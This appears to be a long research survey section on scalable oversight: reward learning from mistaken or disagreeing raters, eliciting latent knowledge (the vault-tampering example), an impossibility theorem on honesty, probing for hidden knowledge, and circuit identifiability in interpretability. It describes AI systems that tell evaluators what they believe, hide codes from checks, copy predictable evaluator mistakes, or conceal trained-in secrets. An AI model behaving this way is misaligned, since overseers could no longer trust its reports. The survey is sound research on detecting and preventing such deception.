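Nobody could write down a rater's probabilities for every possible history of a real system. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that raters think in terms of features, and that a return is a weighted sum of how strongly each feature is present. A learner that knows which features raters believe they see can recover the return if the linear span of the feature combinations raters believe in includes every combination that can really occur.

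Suppose raters judge code by its validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security flaws. They rate several programs, one of which has a security flaw that they miss. Because they believe none of the programs has a flaw, their ratings are compatible with any weight on flaws, including a large positive one. If they then notice a flaw in another program, rate it −4 and rate an otherwise identical program 1, the weight on flaws is −5, and the learner can apply that weight to the flaw they missed. So raters don't have to be right about every example, as long as the learner can identify their mistakes.

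Lang and Forré relax the requirement of knowing the true belief model by allowing any richer model that can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true one can. But a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so expanding the model to include the truth may make the truth impossible to identify. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which nobody had tested when they wrote. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ratings would otherwise determine the return, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

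In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study the case where the learner is the one that can't see everything. It has to infer the hidden state of the world using a model that it has also had to learn. Their bound on the error in the reward has one part that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and another that depends on the error in the inferred states. Extra comparisons don't directly reduce the second part. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the error in the inferred states, so halving it requires cutting that error to about a quarter. The real error in the reward may be smaller than the bound. They assume that the class contains the true model of the world and that the data identify it, so the learner can fix the remaining error by observing the world for longer. Better observation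 of the world would not have revealed how much the CUDA agent's raters dislike hidden errors.

### Raters who disagree for unrecorded reasons

Raters may want different things even when they see everything. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions they received or what mood they were in. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of options equally often, standard training with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning a comparison with another option.

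Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Each rater picks according to their own ranking.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores imply that raters pick B over A about 58 percent of the time, but they actually do so 40 percent of the time. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. The majority could also have made A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would have lowered B's average to 40 percent and put A first with 60.

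Borda count is not obviously a bad way to settle a disagreement, but developers may think they are measuring something else, such as how much good a response does on average. Comparisons alone don't determine that average. Suppose a 60% majority values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 2 and 1. The average value is then 6 for A and 1.4 for B. If the majority's values are instead 2, 1 and 0 and the minority's are 0, 10 and 1, the averages are 1.2 and 4.6. Both populations produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using comparisons alone can always rank options by their average value. Standard training does rank them this way when the hidden context adds independent random noise of the same kind to every option's value, but strong minority interests don't meet this condition. The paper's example is a college adviser chatbot whose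 mostly wealthy users would rather not read about grants for poor students.

In this example, we can at least tell from the data that something is wrong, because no set of Bradley–Terry scores predicts win rates of 60, 60 and 100 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues use such signs by training a reward model to output a range of scores for each response. They tested it on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, but the model was not given labels showing which was which. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77 percent on the harmlessness data and 53 percent on the two combined.

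A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25 percent of prompts designed to elicit one. Judging each response by the bottom of its range of scores reduced this to 13 percent in the better version of the new method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. This handles disagreement cautiously, but finding out what the disagreement is about requires recording the missing context.

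### Reward models that agree until something changes

Training a chatbot against a reward model changes the responses that the reward model scores. Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of this distribution shift in 2023. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, they then made five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, being a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stick to the facts.

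On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4 percent on the Reddit summaries, 69.2 percent on the assistant task and 91.3 percent on factual consistency, with standard deviations below one point. They agreed much less when choosing the best of 16 new responses. On the first two tasks, two reward models of any given size with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as RLHF went on, especially when the penalty for the policy drifting from its starting point was small.

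The reward models for each task learned from the same ratings, so different seeds alone were enough to make them disagree. Their inductive biases filled in the scores that the ratings left undetermined. This doesn't prove that unlimited ratings would also have left those scores undetermined. The assistant models learned from about 22,000 comparisons, so some of their disagreement may have been ordinary sampling error. But even unlimited ratings of the old responses would not determine the score of a new kind of response.

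One precaution is to combine several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues tried groups of five, scoring each response by the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. Groups did better than single models, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. They still failed when all five members made the same mistake. For example, chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts, and summarization models wrote too little when trained for factual accuracy and too much when trained for quality.

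Training several models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so later researchers looked for ways to get varied models with less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including separate output layers on one shared model, small trainable add-ons, and averaging the weights of models trained under different conditions. It reports that groups built from add-ons are harder to exploit than groups built from output layers. However, both start from a single pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues had found that reward models that share a starting point tend to make the same errors.

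Disagreement among reward models is most useful for deciding what to ask raters next. A response that one model scores high and another scores low is a good candidate for a separating observation, provided raters can judge it. Suppose a chatbot's answers keep getting longer during training while its reward rises. If the reward model has seen few long answers, rating some of the new ones should fix the problem. If some raters like long answers and others don't, more ratings will measure the split more precisely, but the developers also need to know who gave which rating and decide whose preference should count.

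If raters skim long answers and assume they are thorough, more of their ratings will only make the reward model more confident that length is good. The developers would need some ratings from people with the time and information to check the answers properly. Lang and colleagues point to research on how best to combine a few of these expensive ratings with many cheap ones. They also suggest letting raters question the AI system about what it did, although a system trained on ratings might learn to tell raters what they already believe.

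## Getting a model to report what it knows

If an AI system truthfully answered questions about its work, raters would not need to see everything it did. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why it is hard to train a system to do this. The problem, known as ELK, is to train a model to report facts that its predictions depend on but its trainers can't see.

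### The diamond in the vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would like.

Some of these actions will look good only because they interfere with the camera. If a robber puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and takes the real one, the video still shows a diamond. But a predictor that foresees this video by modeling the picture must represent the picture somewhere in its internal state, and in this sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

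The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two reporters would do perfectly on such data. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it in the room? | Human simulator: is it in the room? |
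|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a fake picture | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, and the trainers can't label such cases correctly because they are fooled too. The honest reporter is in the hypothesis class, so realizability holds. But a million more videos of the first two kinds wouldn't change the odds between the reporters, so inductive bias determines which one training finds.

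Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because the human simulator predicts them. If each reporter gives its answers with 99 percent confidence, one video that people label wrongly favours the human simulator by 99 to 1, and three favour it by almost a million to 1.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of getting better labels. For example, a person could operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label the videos. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws to exploit and the operator uses number 9. A reporter that imitates an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will get the label wrong, while one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred will get it right. But the second reporter will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. Giving people AI assistants improves the labels further, but the difficulty remains unless the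 assistants can teach people everything the predictor has learned.

People could also run experiments to find out what really happened. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that an experiment needs sensors to record its result and machinery to carry it out, and the AI system may have tampered with either.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Since the two reporters give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues look for differences in how the reporters compute those answers. They treat the search as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a possible world where it fails. The second player doesn't have to show that this world is likely. A method that fails in such a world might still work in practice, but nobody could rely on it without knowing more about the predictor.

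One proposal is to penalise complexity, since the human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, but people see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler, and for similar reasons it can also be faster.

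Another proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes its results. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last, whereas the translator can answer once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. So training could penalise reporters for using late results. The counterexample is a careful robber who first tampers with the camera, and then takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can compute either the truth or what people will believe would say that the diamond is safe.

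A more promising idea is to compare answers across many situations. Suppose some harmless-looking action makes tampering likely, for reasons people don't understand:

1. People put the chance of tampering at 1 percent and the chance that the vault stops the robber at 1 percent, so they expect the diamond to look safe about 2 percent of the time.
2. The predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49 percent, so in its predictions the diamond looks safe about half the time.
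3. The human simulator has to explain all these safe-looking videos using human beliefs. It divides them evenly, reporting tampering in 25 percent of cases and a successful defence in another 25 percent, but almost never both.
4. If the two events were independent, both would happen in about 6 percent of cases. The simulator's answers therefore contain a strange negative correlation, which the direct translator's do not.

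Trainers could penalise such correlations. A dishonest reporter could then work out which correlations people will check and adjust its answers to remove them. That takes extra computation, perhaps more than honest translation would, and Christiano and colleagues say their argument against this penalty is far from conclusive.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Several entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, even if the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in the other. They suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

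A reporter can satisfy this by using the state as a random seed. Suppose a person watching a certain video would think the diamond is 90 percent likely to be safe. The reporter could output "stolen" for an arbitrary tenth of the internal states that lead to this video, and "safe" for the rest. Its answers would then vary with the state for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

One could require the answers to be useful to another AI system, for example in reconstructing the predictor's state. Random-looking answers are much less useful for this. But the reporter might hide a code in answers that people can't check, such as claims about the far side of the moon. The Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this, so it gave prizes to proposals that only a sophisticated hidden code could defeat.

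Sam Marks won a prize for requiring that small changes in the world produce small changes in the answers. In a series of ten robberies, for example, the fake picture might go up twice as fast each time, until in the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator answers "stolen" nine times and then switches to "safe", while the translator answers "stolen" every time. The requirement works only if similar worlds correspond to similar internal states in the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, inserting a "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes, so even the honest translator's answers will jump after a small change in state.

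None of these failures shows that the problem is unsolvable. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with additional nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when deciding.

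In the first example, an AI system reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The diagram has arrows from the measurements and the question to the system's answer. It also has arrows from sunshine to the measurements, because sunshine affects the temperature. The developers have no record of sunshine and can't check answers about it, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the reward. Sunshine is a latent variable for the developers, and the challenge is to get the system to answer honestly about it anyway.

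Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's model of the world, given what the agent observes. A football referee relying on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. So will a referee who wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes.

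If an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the answer, its best guess is the truth. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that acts optimally under every distribution shift must have an accurate causal model of its environment. Rewarding such an agent for true answers therefore also rewards it for honest ones, provided that the developers can recognise a true answer.

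Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals make the same policies optimal in every training situation. The goals are then observationally equivalent in training, and an agent can pursue the wrong one afterwards without losing any skill. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen with any goal, not only honesty.

To apply this to honesty, they add an evaluator to the diagram. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise. An agent that always predicts the verdict is an evaluation simulator, which generalises the human simulator.

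According to Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an AI system checks computer code, and the engineer who evaluates it overlooks a certain kind of bug 80 percent of the time. When the system sees such a bug, answering "correct" earns a reward with probability 0.8 and answering "incorrect" earns one with probability 0.2, so the best policy is to give the wrong answer. If the engineer overlooked the bug only 30 percent of the time, and unpredictably, the honest answer would earn more. In this model, then, only predictable mistakes do harm. The proof covers only the agent's answers in the training situations, so an agent could copy the engineer's mistakes there and be honest elsewhere.

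**Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof uses two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals make the same answers optimal as long as the evaluator is right, but they require opposite answers when, for example, the evaluator is an engineer and the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

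### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 5.2 depends mostly on the assumption that a method is "indifferent" between an honest agent and a simulator, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce either. It follows almost immediately that the method may produce the simulator. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often training would go wrong.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a training algorithm can have a strong inductive bias even if its feedback depends only on behaviour. If gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, always found the direct translator first, simple training on easy questions would work. Nobody has shown that it does, so developers can't be certain, and the definition of indifference requires only this uncertainty.

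To break the condition, a method must treat the honest agent and the simulator differently. Requiring more capability is not enough. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a method that continues training until the agent reaches some level of capability. It distinguishes weak agents from strong ones, but an honest agent and a simulator can be equally strong.

Developers could instead look for separating observations. If they plant subtle bugs in some code, they know the right answer even when the engineer doesn't, so an agent that imitates the engineer will lose reward. But they still won't penalize an agent that imitates the engineer together with the people who planted the bugs. The theorem also applies to this better evaluator if some other situation would still fool it. Planting bugs is still progress if the situations that fool the new evaluator are rare or harmless, but the theorem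 doesn't establish whether they are.

The remaining options are to find out which agents training tends to produce when several fit equally well, or to use feedback that depends on an agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting that feedback from interpretability methods, which study how a network computes its answers.

The paper assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem of translating between very different concepts doesn't arise. It also says that its results apply to systems that aren't agents, such as Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose as honest by design.

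### Telling the model who is judging

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to influence what a model learns from flawed evaluators by describing those evaluators to the model. Each training prompt includes a label describing the evaluator. After training, the developers use a label that describes a better evaluator than any in the training data, and hope that the model behaves accordingly.

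One experiment trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on politically slanted writing in four styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labeled with its slant. The model then responded to 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides under a new label, "unbiased". Another AI model judged that it treated the two sides even-handedly in 64.8 percent of pairs, compared with 49.8 percent after the same training without labels and 49.4 percent after training with shuffled labels.

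Before any of this training, the model had scored 82.0 percent, though it also refused more requests. The labels therefore recovered a little under half of the even-handedness that the slanted training had removed. The judging model was closely related to the one that wrote the training texts, and Harris and colleagues treat the results as evidence only of the effect's direction.

The other experiment was about flattery. A user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was right. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned s, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The label gave s as a "suggestibility level" of 33 to 100 percent. When tested with a label of 0 percent, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent after training without labels. The 21.6 percent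 average combines six runs that learned to follow the labels well with three that did not.

The reward scheme explains much of this result. The average of s is 1, so without labels, agreeing with a wrong answer and correcting it earned the same reward on average. With labels, the model could learn that correcting the user earned more reward whenever the label was below 67 percent, as it was in about half the training prompts. When the label was 0 percent, the model only had to keep doing what had already earned more reward at 40 percent. This is much easier than the vault problem, where every evaluator available in training would miss the most sophisticated tampering.

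The prize results describe a similar proposal and a counterexample to it. The proposal is to train a reporter on judgments from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, tag each judgment with the evaluator's position in the series, and then ask for the judgment of an evaluator far beyond the last. But the simplest way to fit the data may be to model how the tagged judgments were actually produced. No real evaluator could have produced the new tag, so the most likely explanation for it would be some kind of accident, and the model might behave badly. Harris and colleagues discuss much the same worry, and they expect models to take the labels at face value to some extent, but they are unsure.

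### Searching for truth inside a model

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a model's knowledge without using any labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes the method:

1. Write pairs of opposite statements, x⁺ and x⁻, such as "The diamond is in the room" and "The diamond is not in the room".
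2. Give each statement to a language model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at one layer.
3. Train a probe, here a simple linear classifier, to turn the activations for each statement into a number p between 0 and 1.

The probe's training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is zero if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features in a language model besides truth would have this structure.

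Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can achieve the best possible loss. Take any yes-or-no property of a pair, such as whether it mentions a diamond, and let h be 1 if the pair has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. All 2^100 (about 10^30) ways of assigning yes and no to 100 pairs therefore achieve a perfect score. One is the truth, another is its exact opposite, and another is what a typical person would say. The search can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator any better than training on easy questions could.

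A linear probe can use such a property only if the model's activations represent it linearly. Which one it finds depends on inductive bias. Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict, which suggests that the consistency condition has little effect on which property the probe finds.

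*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this to the search favouring whichever feature stands out most in the difference between the two halves of a pair. Even a random word added to a text can mislead the search. The word appears in both halves, so it should cancel out, but it can change how the model represents the difference between them.

Later methods have not solved the problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets are too convenient. In these datasets, no feature stands out more than truth, the training examples are balanced, and every question has an answer the model can give. For each property, they built datasets that lack it, then tested label-free methods and training on easy questions. No method did reliably well on any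 of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

### Models that give wrong answers on purpose

Researchers can also train a probe on labelled data. In 2024 Alex Mallen and colleagues tested this on "quirky" language models, which they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong.

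That was an early sign that a model's output can differ from its internal information in a way researchers can detect. However, the researchers had to know the right answers to score the probes. The experiment could therefore distinguish the right answer from Bob's answer, but not from what a well-informed person would conclude. Any test on questions that people can already answer has the same limitation.

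In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. For example, one model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried various techniques to discover the secret. In every setting, the most effective techniques were based on writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue it, which requires no access to the model's internals.

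*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines models that their developers trained to suppress information about sensitive topics. Techniques for encouraging honesty consistently brought out more information than the models normally gave. None of the techniques used data about those topics, so the information must have come from the models. Some of the most successful techniques seemed to work by making it harder for a model to withhold information rather than by making it more honest.

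Looking inside such models for hidden knowledge has had mixed results. The study of censored models found no evidence that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people may be able to interpret, were effective for this purpose. *MechELK* (2026) combines sparse autoencoders with tests of which internal features affect a model's answers, and reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive.

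These techniques would be useful against a system that conceals something its developers could understand. It is less clear that they would help with the vault, because a human simulator has no hidden answer to reveal. If an auditor started the simulator's reply with "In fact, the diamond", the simulator might continue with whatever a person watching the video would say next.

### Choosing the right translation

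Even a reporter that only translates the predictor's state could mislead people, because the trainers' answers don't determine what the words mean. Suppose the predictor's state consists of four yes-or-no variables, giving 16 possible states, and the trainers have labelled 10 of them. A translation of "the diamond is in the room" is a rule that assigns yes or no to each of the 16 states. There are 2^6, or 64, such rules that match all ten labels.

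A general version of this problem follows from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. A reporter can therefore search for an interpretation of the predictor that agrees with whatever its trainers believe. If the trainers sometimes mistake a fake for the diamond, the interpretation of "diamond" that best fits the training data will be something like "object that looks like a diamond on camera". The reporter's answers will then be useless to the owner of the diamond, even though they are accurate under that interpretation.

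One reply is that most of these readings are artificial, and that a good translation should use distinctions that the predictor uses. Christiano and colleagues include a similar condition among their informal signs of knowledge, which is that some feature of the model's computation should track the fact in question and that this tracking should improve the model's predictions. This condition would exclude most of the 64 rules but not "looks like a diamond on camera", because the predictor's task is to work out what the camera will show.

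Choosing between the remaining readings would require studying how the predictor arrives at its predictions. One suggestion is to have experts do this, starting with small parts of the network and following each concept from the point in training where it first appears, and to train the reporter on their answers. The reporter would learn to take the predictor's structure into account, but it would also copy any mistakes the experts make consistently.

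## Explaining what a trained network computes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find which algorithm a trained network has learned. They have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can read every weight and set any activation to any value. But *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can know everything about a network as a mathematical object and still not understand how it works. They need a shorter description that people can follow, and several incompatible descriptions may fit the same network.

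A mechanistic hypothesis has two parts, an algorithm and its location in the network. For example, the algorithm for recognising rectangles might be to detect edges, then right angles, and then check that there are four right angles. The location specifies which neurons carry each intermediate result, and which activations count as "right angle" and which as "no right angle". The part of the network that supposedly runs the algorithm is called a circuit.

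### Three tests on a tiny network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. The circuit could be A alone, B alone, or both.

The simplest test is circuit error. The researcher switches off everything outside the proposed circuit and counts how often the output differs from the full network's. All three circuits have zero error. With B set to zero, A still produces the right output every time, and B does the same with A set to zero.

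An interchange intervention tests whether a neuron carries a particular intermediate result. The researcher runs the network on one input, records the neuron's activation, and inserts it while the network processes another input. If the neuron carries that result, the output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts. Under the hypothesis that A alone carries X, inserting A's value for X = 0 into a run with X = 1 should change the output to 0, but B keeps it at 1. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

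Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, replaces each activation with one from another input that is equivalent at that point according to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should make no difference. Under the hypothesis that B is irrelevant, B's value can come from any input. But when X is 0 and B's value comes from an input of 1, the output is wrong.

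If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the results are:

| Proposed circuit | Circuit error | Interchange accuracy | Errors under scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| B alone | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| A and B together | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The swaps are separating observations, and here they leave only one candidate. Already knowing that there were two pathways helped. In a large network, finding the interventions that separate redundant pathways is an open problem, as *The Dead Salmons* notes.

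Scrubbing is also a weaker test of hypotheses that attribute more information to a neuron, because they permit fewer swaps. If the hypothesis is that a neuron carries everything about the input, the only permitted swap is with an identical input, so nothing changes and the hypothesis can't fail.

The table also shows that "A alone" passes when the researcher sets B to zero and fails when B gets a value from another input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that this choice of replacement value mattered in a 0.6-billion-parameter language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions hardly changed that preference. The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, so although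 the preference depended on them, there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

### Passing is not proof

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests. The circuit should outperform the full model as often as the full model outperforms it. When the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be independent of the full model's. The circuit should also have no unnecessary connections.

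They tested six published circuits. The two that had been built into a network by hand passed all three tests. The other four came from trained transformers. A circuit for continuing repeated patterns passed the second and third tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only the third. The remaining two, one for working out who receives an object in a sentence and one for choosing a later year, failed all three. All four circuits from trained transformers were still far better than random parts of the network.

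Each of these tests assumes that the circuit is ideal and looks for evidence against that assumption, so a pass means only that the evidence wasn't strong enough to reject it. Suppose a circuit outperforms the full model on 60 percent of prompts, while an ideal circuit would do so on 50 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a test with 20 prompts would detect the difference about 13 percent of the time, while one with 1,000 prompts would almost always detect it.

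More prompts remove that problem but can still leave rival explanations. In the tiny network, a researcher who happened to test A first could report a circuit error of zero and never learn that B does equally well.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all the competing explanations of a network. They trained networks small enough to let them enumerate candidate explanations, and kept those that met the field's standards perfectly. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

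They searched in two ways. First, they found circuits with zero error and then looked for readings, which interpret each neuron as a logic gate that fits its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it passed every interchange test. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each.

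They then repeated the searches on many networks trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. The true numbers of readings are higher, because the search covered only the sparser circuits.

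Large counts like these do not always reflect serious disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. In some of them, one neuron in the first layer computes NAND, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and another computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer can then be read either as computing the OR of these two or as copying the NAND. The two readings differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. A researcher could force the first two neurons into that state to see which reading is right, but the result would not affect how the network handles real inputs.

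Other readings differ in the threshold above which an activation counts as 1 rather than 0. The same second-layer neuron has three levels of activation, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. With a lower threshold, the neuron represents "not both inputs are 1", and with a higher one it represents "exactly one input is 1", which is already the answer to the whole problem.

In the algorithm search on this network, only four of 56 formulas for XOR had a valid mapping. These four form two pairs. The formulas within each pair differ only in whether some intermediate results are negated, and one pair is the other with a redundant step added. The search therefore came close to identifying the algorithm, even though four formulas remained. Its location was still uncertain, since either of two neurons could carry one of the intermediate results.

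Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates, after which there was no clear change. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which were small enough to search, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

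### Maps that can align anything

In these searches, a simple rule connected activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. Information in larger networks is often spread over many neurons, so researchers apply an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and then run interchange tests on those coordinates. Most researchers use linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend or fold them.

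Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm can then be perfectly aligned with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
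- The network performs the task correctly.

If every input leaves a different state in a layer, the state identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can contain a table giving the value of the algorithm's variable for every state. After a swap, the map can convert the new value into whichever state makes the later layers produce the output the algorithm requires. The interchange test then succeeds even though the map performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

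Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names, then picks one. With a flexible map, it aligned perfectly with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters whose weights were still random. The two smallest models could not do the task even after training.

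Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that they were detecting something real, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize that intuition.

As with Lang and Forré's richer models of what raters believe, allowing more maps makes it easier to include the true one but harder to single it out. Allowing only linear maps risks excluding the true one, because a linear map will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do contain clearly non-linear representations. The lack of known examples in large language models is some support for linear maps,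 but researchers who look mainly with linear tools are unlikely to find any.

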